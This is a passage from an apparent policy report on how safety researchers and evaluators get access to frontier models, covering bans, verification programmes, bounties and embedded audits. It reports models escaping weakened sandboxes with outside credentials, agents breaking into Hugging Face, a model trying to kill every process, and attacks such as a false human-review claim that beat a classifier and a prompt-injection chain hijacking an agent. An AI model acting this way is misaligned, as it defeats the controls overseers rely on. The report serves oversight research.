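In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic, but the company now has one. A banned user can log in and fill out a form, and a member of a suspended organisation can request a review of the whole organisation. Banned users can usually export their data, which matters to researchers whose only record of an experiment is in the account, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

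Users can appeal to OpenAI through a link in its notice or a separate form. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant context, so a researcher can explain her study. But in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter who had pasted job applicants' CVs into ChatGPT quotes a rejection stating that OpenAI would "no longer consider additional requests". The recruiter suspected that no human had read the appeal.

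Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) for 2024, a later edition for 2025, and the current page (Anthropic, 2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
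| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them.

The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans in that period, but the number of wrongful bans could be far higher because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Someone running thousands of fake accounts won't appeal each ban, but an innocent user may also give up or never see the appeal form. The totals therefore set no useful upper limit on the number of wrongful bans.

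Anthropic doesn't break down its totals of banned accounts by reason or type of user, so they can't show how many researchers were banned. Wrongly banning 1,000 safety researchers would do serious harm to the field, but their accounts would make up less than 0.01% of the total. OpenAI is not known to publish comparable totals.

### Evidence that researchers are deterred

A researcher who fears a ban may change her study or drop it. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers wait until others have published similar work without trouble, while some test milder attacks than they would like or share their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and with their colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who had already been deterred. These conversations are decent evidence that deterrence exists, but they can't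 show how common it is.

The popularity of open models is weak evidence that researchers fear suspension. In 2024 much of this research used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could attack them without risking an account. But researchers also choose open models because they are free to run and easy to inspect.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used simulated attacks on five open-weight models to examine how the instructions given to red-teamers affect what they find. In the ethics statement, the researchers say they accepted a narrower set of models "rather than proceed without permission". As a result, the study can't show whether the same effect appears in the closed models that most people use. This documented decision is better evidence than a general complaint, but it comes from a single study and concerns permission more than fear of a ban.

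Unexplained bans probably lead researchers to avoid more activities than the rules alone would. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, says Anthropic suspended about 70 users at the company in April 2026 without giving a reason. Before learning that the whole company was affected, the employee tried to recall anything they might have done to cause the suspension. A safety researcher in that position would think of many activities that could have caused it and might stop all of them.

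Researchers still publish many jailbreak studies on closed models, and Longpre and colleagues themselves described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so deterrence is clearly far from complete. No published survey seems to have measured it, and abandoned studies are hard to count because they rarely result in a paper. A useful survey would have to include researchers who moved to other topics, and ask what they had planned to test and why they stopped.

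## Verification and trusted-access programmes

A developer that knows who its customers are can block fewer of their requests. In the earlier classifier example, one request in 10,000 was harmful and just under 2% of alarms were genuine. If a vetted group sent only one harmful request in a million, the same classifier would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each harmful request it caught, so about 0.02% of its alarms would be genuine. That is below the threshold of about 0.1% calculated earlier for blocking to make sense. The developer should therefore answer a flagged request from someone in the vetted group, even though it should block the same request from an anonymous user.

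Trusted access works only while the group stays almost free of attackers. Above about five harmful requests per million, blocking becomes the better choice again, and a thief with one stolen password could send enough to pass that threshold in an afternoon. This helps explain why developers ask about account security as well as identity.

### The schemes compared

The main programmes cover cybersecurity and biology. The most detailed published rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which Anthropic expanded in October.

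| | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it loosens | What stays blocked | Numbers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Identity, type of security work, account security; proof of expertise for higher tiers | Cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Destructive attacks, extortion, election interference; everything covered by other safeguards | No total given; at most 75 or 25 users per organisation in the upper tiers |
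| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Anthropic vets applicants under a scheme it developed with the US government | Biology safeguards, for professional research | Everything covered by other safeguards | "First participants" by September; no total given |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Organisations Anthropic selected | Now part of the cyber programme's top tier | Access to Mythos models for cyberdefence | As in the cyber programme | About 150 added in one expansion |
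| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and teams | Identity | Cybersecurity checks | Data theft, malware, unauthorised testing | Planned in April 2026 for thousands of individuals |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, purpose, insider-risk controls | Biology checks on its main models | Uses outside the approved application | No total given |

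Anthropic's cyber programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

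The second tier, Red Team Access, has much stricter requirements than the first, Defense Access. An applicant for Defense Access needs multi-factor authentication and must replace its API keys every week. From 15 December 2026 it also needs phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use long-lived keys. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and proof of expertise. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation, for instance, needs at least two certified testers and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year.

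Anthropic lists the evidence that in-house teams, testing firms and government teams should each provide, but lists none for academic laboratories. A university can apply as an organisation, but a laboratory that wants to measure how well Claude writes exploits would probably have to present itself as an in-house red team. The university's IT department, not the laboratory, is likely to hold the security certificates.

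Approved users may still face refusals and blocks on permitted work, but the lower tier can help a researcher quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application within three hours. Under its earlier rules, which applied at the time, the programme had a single level of access.

The life sciences programme opened more slowly. In early September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a software vendor's guide, described it as invitation-only. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it said life scientists could apply. The programme also loosens biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, so laboratories can benefit without using Mythos.

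Project Glasswing began in April 2026 so that selected companies and software maintainers could use Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic later added members in more than fifteen countries. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing members move into Specialized Access without fresh approval for current models, so they skip the review that new applicants for that tier must pass.

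OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a team. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and considers Anthropic's similar. OpenAI's newer Daybreak programme is also for cybersecurity.

In biology, OpenAI separates access to its main models from access to GPT-Rosalind, which it recommends to organisations that need its most capable biology models. Its *Trusted access for life sciences* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a narrower scheme for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers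 doing beneficial work.

In 2025 Google also restricted Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, to research use by selected professionals and organisations, including non-governmental organisations.

### No exemption for alignment work

None of the schemes in the table covers model organisms, deception tests or training on outputs. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves the usage policy in force, so an approved researcher would still need separate authorisation to jailbreak Claude. The life sciences programme leaves all non-biology safeguards in place. OpenAI's biology terms include biosafety, biosecurity and "responsible-research activities" among the approved uses, but every approved use must be biology research.

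Cyber verification could indirectly help some alignment studies. Suppose a team gives an agent an ordinary programming task and a chance to break into a practice server, to see whether it does so. If a classifier stops the agent halfway through, the team can't see what it would have done. Verification could make these interruptions less frequent, which would improve the test. But if the agent tries to write an exploit, the team would probably need Red Team Access, which an independent researcher can't get.

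Neither Anthropic programme would help with a restriction that the company introduced in September. Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier context in a conversation while keeping the record of its earlier thinking. It did so because, by its account, distillers used such edits to extract Claude's thinking. A researcher might want to make the same kind of edit in a deception test, for instance by planting a false answer and checking whether Claude corrects or defends it. Existing accounts were exempt at first, but Anthropic plans to apply the change to everyone with future models.

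A programme for alignment researchers would need different criteria from one for security researchers. A security firm can point to a published vulnerability or a tester's certificate, but alignment research has no comparable credential. Developers could still check publications, funding and a written study plan. They would also have to decide which restrictions to lift for approved researchers, because turning off a classifier does not remove the contract clauses or model refusals that many alignment studies run into.

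### Credits and early access

The programmes that accept alignment researchers mainly provide API credits. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives them free credits for Anthropic's standard models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, and it supported the emergent-misalignment experiments, which used OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service.

Anthropic's science programmes are larger. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year subscription places, with standard places free and premium places at $15 a month. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partner organisations in a separate scheme that gives scientists free credits and had supported hundreds of projects by then. Neither programme loosens Fable's biology filter.

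Some programmes offer researchers early access to a model rather than funding. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test o3 before its release. Early access can help researchers publish while a model is still current, but it doesn't by itself remove the model's safeguards. Developers sometimes remove them under contracts for pre-release testing, as the next section explains.

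### Paying people to break the safeguards

A bug bounty is a reward for finding and reporting a flaw. Unlike credits, a bounty for jailbreaks authorises participants to do what the developer's usage policy normally forbids. The filters stay in place, since participants are there to attack them.

In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It brought back participants from an earlier round, while new ones had to apply for an invitation and show experience. Such programmes can produce useful evidence. Sharma and colleagues estimated that people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though the prototype also refused many harmless requests.

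Researchers who take part in a bounty can't necessarily publish what they find. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI bounty it launched that October and told people to report them through its products instead. Researchers couldn't easily use these programmes to compare jailbreaks across developers, since each developer chooses the target and the topic, and OpenAI's participants can't freely publish their findings.

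### A three-person nonprofit applies

An American nonprofit with a director, a programmer and a British virologist might want to test whether Mythos 5.2 can help someone fix a failed virus experiment. Fable 5.2 would not be a suitable substitute, because its fallbacks to Opus would distort the score. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes this problem in SecureBio's own tests, where some newer models score below older ones because their safeguards make them refuse the tasks.

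Anthropic's verification portal accepts nonprofits as organisations, so a registered nonprofit is unlikely to be rejected because of its institutional status. An informal group of three researchers would have no registration number to enter. Its members could apply as individuals for the lowest tier of the cyber programme, but that tier wouldn't change the biology safeguards, so they would still need the life sciences programme.

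In early September the programme was invitation-only, so the nonprofit could not have joined unless Anthropic had invited it. It can now apply, and the biggest uncertainty is whether its project qualifies. Anthropic designed the programme for professional life-science research and development, whereas the nonprofit is studying an AI model. A reviewer could reasonably count biosecurity testing as life-science work, but could also decide that it should be done through Anthropic's contracted testing.

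Nationality could be a problem even for researchers at American organisations. The British virologist would probably have lost access in June, when the US government restricted Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. She could have qualified because her employer is American, but a similar nonprofit in London would not have.

Money would probably matter less. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A test of 1,000 questions, with 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens each, would cost $16 for input and $200 for output, or $216 per run. Ten runs would cost $2,160, which is less than many laboratory instruments.

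OpenAI's biology scheme fits the project better on paper, because biosecurity is an approved use, but its security requirements are harder for a group this small to meet. OpenAI asks whether the applicant has ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, separate duties for people with special privileges and a named person who watches for insider threats. In a three-person office, that person would also be one of the people being monitored. Applicants tick the statements that apply, so a missing control may not mean automatic rejection, but it gives OpenAI a reason to refuse.

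The nonprofit would also have to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies from covering these claims if they can't lawfully agree to do so, but it doesn't exempt small charities.

The nonprofit can probably ask many of its virology questions if either company admits it, but it still can't ask everything a risk assessment might require. Anthropic's usage policy still forbids work on making a pathogen more transmissible, even to test whether Claude would answer correctly. The nonprofit would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to run that test.

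### The loss of Mythos 5 in June 2026

Vetted users can lose access to a model without doing anything wrong. When Mythos 5 launched on 9 June, only Project Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers could use it, according to the healthcare outlet HLTH (2026). Later that month, US export controls made it unavailable to them too.

The trouble began with a jailbreak of Fable 5. DIGIT reports that, according to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* instead attributes the discovery to the US government. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same episode.

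The government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist's guest post for Cremieux. Anthropic took both models offline. It may have had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from other users, particularly inside companies and universities that employ both.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 was available to the general public again by 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American users, as ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. More than two months later, it launched Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only.

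The security benefit is disputed. Anthropic noted that models such as its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. The government may have worried more that the jailbreak could also work on other kinds of requests.

Even a suspension of a few weeks can ruin a study that compares a model's behaviour over time. A foreign laboratory would have fared worst because it would not have regained access when the model returned. The episode also gives red-teamers a reason to hesitate before reporting a serious jailbreak, since their colleagues could lose access as a result.

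### Developers choosing their examiners

Anthropic decides who may use Mythos for biology, including people who may want to check its claims about the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, urges the company to support independent risk assessments and develop new tests with third parties. Anthropic had concluded that the model fell short of its next risk tier, which concerns whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Outsiders who wanted to challenge that conclusion by testing the model would need Anthropic's approval.

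The anonymous biologist on Cremieux suspects that Anthropic exaggerates the biological danger, and argues that it makes strong claims with little public evidence of expertise in biology. If the biologist is right, the safeguards are stricter than they need to be. Checking this requires the same access that critics who think Anthropic understates the risk need, and both groups depend on Anthropic's permission to get it.

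Both companies also keep broad discretion to restrict access after granting it. OpenAI may suspend access or add conditions whenever it considers this necessary for safety or "its business". Anthropic ties its power to withdraw cyber access to activity that violates its policies. As with account bans, a nonprofit whose next study depends on the same access has a reason to phrase its criticism carefully. There is, however, no well-known case of either company restricting access to punish an unflattering result.

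Small groups face a further disadvantage because vetting rewards an existing reputation. Based on an early group of applicants, AppSec Santa suggested that approval favoured people with public work tied to an organisation, such as published vulnerabilities or conference talks. Anthropic's current evidence requirements for Red Team Access are consistent with this. Large companies can also spread the cost of security controls over many users. Developers can reduce small groups' disadvantage, as Anthropic does with Defense Access by accepting individuals and aiming to answer them within two days.

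Anthropic also defends vetting by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. If the company couldn't distinguish a biologist from someone working for such a programme, it would have to block both or help both. Verification lets it give the biologist capabilities that it would otherwise withhold from everyone.

Checking identity documents isn't enough, because many of the scientists in Anthropic's September misuse report could probably have proved who they were. One had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu research, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Anthropic therefore also has to judge what an institution does and whom it serves. For its cyber programme, it considers whether a government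 could compel an organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

These judgements are reasonable for models that might help with weapons, because a foreign university and a front for a weapons programme may both have a registered address and a plausible research plan. But they also leave the most room for favouritism. Developers could make favouritism easier to detect, without telling attackers how to pass the checks, by publishing how many universities, nonprofits and companies apply to each programme, how many they admit, and whether the rejected applicants were mainly small or foreign.

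## Unfiltered access inside developers and for invited evaluators

Vetted customers get looser filters, but the model they use still refuses what it was trained to refuse, and they can't see how it changed during training. A developer's own safety team works with less restricted versions and gets them earlier. Developers also lend some of these versions to government institutes and a few invited evaluators.

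### What a developer's own staff can use

Developers save many versions of a model during training. Anthropic tests some of these snapshots and also has a helpful-only version. Staff can compare snapshots to find when an unwanted behavior appeared, which a customer with only the finished model can't do.

Helpful-only models matter most in tests related to weapons. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. If the model were filtered, blocked questions would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

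Anthropic also lists uplift trials among its evidence about Mythos 5. It concluded that the model could save even experts substantial time on work relevant to known weapons, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, but it was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models.

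Staff can also read the model's full reasoning and record its activations. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's activations indicated that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive as it took them. An outsider who saw only the actions could easily mistake them for honest errors.

Employees also get new models first. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the model's system card. By October, Anthropic had trained three more models that it hadn't released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The article draws on a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5. METR considered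 these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Still, Anthropic's safety researchers can write their tests with an assistant that no outside researcher can use.

### Limits on the staff

Employees don't get every model immediately. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

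Developers also monitor the AI agents their staff use, and METR has tested some of this monitoring from inside, according to its *Updates*. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These monitors are meant to detect misbehaving agents, so they probably interfere with a virology question less than a misuse classifier does.

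OpenAI also paused internal use of one model in 2026 and later brought it back in limited form, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In one incident, the model had tried to end every process it was allowed to end on the machine where it was working, but the command timed out. OpenAI made its first controls deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, a problem similar to the one Fable's users complained about.

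Employees with access also have a duty of confidentiality. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. A safety researcher inside the company may therefore be able to run almost any test but hesitate to discuss it with the outsiders best placed to check it.

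### The levels of access in between

The table compares typical arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Individual agreements vary, particularly for invited evaluators.

| | Safeguards active | Time allowed | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | None on helpful-only versions | Throughout development | Company decides what it releases |
| Government institutes | Anything from none to the full set | Repeated access before and after release | Full agreements are not public |
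| Invited evaluators such as METR | Varies; can include versions without harmlessness training | Days to months | Developer can usually withhold confidential material; some past agreements required approval of reports |
| Vetted users | Trained refusals and most filters; looser filters in the approved field | As long as approval lasts | No announced review, but the developer can withdraw access |
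| Ordinary accounts | All | As long as the account lasts | No review, but the developer can close the account |

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented case of government access. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models with every level of protection, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to the defences. It also told them how its safeguards were designed, what weaknesses it knew of and which requests its classifiers should block.

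The testers could also see the classifier's scores, which helps in refining an attack. Suppose a jailbreak scores 0.97, a reworded version scores 0.80, and the classifier blocks anything above 0.5. An ordinary user sees only that both were blocked, while a tester with the scores learns that the rewording helped and develops it further. The institutes found that a false claim of human review could get text past the classifier. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one attack.

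Private evaluators get less consistent terms. Anthropic gives its external testers versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For a risk report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train a model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google pilot in which the company can't see the evaluator's prompts.

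### One model, two scores

Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. With the earlier fallback formula, this 0.7-point gap gives a rough estimate of how often Fable's extra safeguards intervened. Anthropic lists Opus 5.5 at 58.7% on the same test, 16.6 points below Mythos. If the fallback model trailed Mythos by the same amount on the flagged tasks, it handled about 4% of the benchmark's tasks (0.7 / 16.6). Fable actually falls back to older Opus models, which may trail by more, so the share could be even lower. A researcher could reasonably use Fable for this benchmark.

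Fable scores are missing for cybersecurity and protein design, but Anthropic's figures for Opus 5.5 without safeguards allow a rough comparison. On CVE Rediscovery, which tests whether models can find 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos scored 89.6% and Opus 81.3%. If Fable passed every task to a fallback model as good as Opus 5.5 without safeguards, it would score 8.3 points below Mythos. On the same assumption, the gap would be 8.7 points on CyScenarioBench, another cybersecurity test, and 2.5 points on protein design. The real gaps could be much larger, because the fallback models are older and have their own safeguards. They would be smaller if Fable's filters let many of the tasks through.

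Even the Mythos scores may understate the model's abilities, because Mythos can still refuse. A benchmark also measures what the model does alone, so a high score for rediscovering known vulnerabilities doesn't show how much faster a criminal gang would find and use new ones with its help. An uplift trial measures what people can do with the model.

Turning off the filters also doesn't make a test realistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to show that results mean much outside the tested settings. Anthropic found that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being tested than those from any other recent Claude model, which makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

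### What the extra access revealed

Some dangerous behaviour appears only if a test can run to the end. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. A cybersecurity classifier might interrupt the same test on Fable.

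In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations and gone beyond the intended limits of the tests. One incident occurred on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. OpenAI stressed that the models had reduced safeguards and that these settings didn't reflect ordinary use. That is a fair reason not to apply the result to the models customers use, but it is less reassuring about what a model would do if an attacker removed its safeguards, which this kind of test is designed to examine.

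These incidents also support the developers' case for being selective about who gets unfiltered access. A model without its usual safeguards can harm people outside the experiment, even when a government institute is running it. A small laboratory with a badly configured test network could cause the same problem and take longer to notice.

Early access can help even if the final test uses the ordinary product. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers couldn't use them. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through misleading text. The combination worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent was using.

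METR's study of Anthropic relied on access to internal data rather than on the removal of filters. From August to October 2026, METR examined scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public couldn't use. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, which tests of released models would not have revealed.

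### No disclosed outside review of biological risk

The outside testing disclosed for Mythos 5.1 had a notable gap. In the critique mentioned in the previous section, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic let third parties test a near-final version for risks such as autonomy but disclosed no independent review of chemical and biological risk. MCNAIR agreed that the model probably couldn't replace the specialists needed to develop a new weapon, but was concerned that outsiders had to take too much of the evidence on trust.

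The conclusion depended heavily on expert judgement. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic may have consulted fewer than ten experts for some evaluations, and only three on chemical weapons. MCNAIR also suspected that an automated RNA-design test had underestimated the model, because by MCNAIR's calculation the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. An outside reviewer with the unfiltered model could rerun the test with a larger budget.

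Anthropic may have commissioned a review without disclosing it, but an undisclosed review can't reassure the public. For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic named METR, AISI and a group called Frontier Design as pre-release testers. Help Net Security's account doesn't specify whether any of them tested biology.

### Control over publication

Evaluators who get more information from inside a company can usually publish a smaller share of it. METR previously had to submit some of its reports to developers for approval. The companies covered in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could decide what METR disclosed from their non-public evidence, but they had no right to approve the report itself.

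METR has used this freedom to disagree with its hosts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February analysis of automated AI research and said publicly that the analysis didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought, for example, that a small staff survey was poor evidence about the overall risk. The nonprofit accepts no payment for evaluations, though it accepts model access and usage credits from developers.

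Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the November study that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a better safety reason than most, because the study was about what speeds up AI development. Anthropic did leave in the finding that its own risk report had understated the acceleration. But the redactions also protect its lead over competitors, and readers can't tell which passages it removed for which reason.

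Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it only redacted confidential information. Under Anthropic's rule, a university group doing its first evaluation would have less freedom to publish than METR.

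### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period, with access close to an employee's. The case for embedding evaluators became stronger after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI first gave outside investigators two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

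On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish key findings without its editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A critical report could put a much larger Accenture contract at risk.

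In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the resident teams that examine large banks. Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, so readers will need to know which questions they left out. The November study of AI acceleration was a separate project that began before Amodei's commitment.

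OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| | Task | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
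| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated | Narrower than the study METR proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; longer follow-up planned for 2027 | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Problems visible in a model's internals during training | Not stated | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

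This is much more than an API customer gets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But assessors still get less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

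Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An employee who wants to report a problem that her managers have overlooked might not contact Apollo under these terms, especially after the October dismissals.

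Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the projects as credible work that OpenAI allowed voluntarily. His view seems right for a pilot, but the access doesn't yet match Altman's promise.

Companies have reason to keep these groups small, because secrets could leak through each evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The companies have considered having their own staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would protect trade secrets but prevent any one person from comparing Claude and GPT with the safeguards off.

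## Developers testing each other's models with safeguards relaxed

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other run safety tests on their models with some filters relaxed. The tests included jailbreaks and requests for help with weapons, and an ordinary customer could lose her account for trying either. Both companies published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

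### How the exercise worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. All six models were already on sale, and the testers used them through the public APIs.

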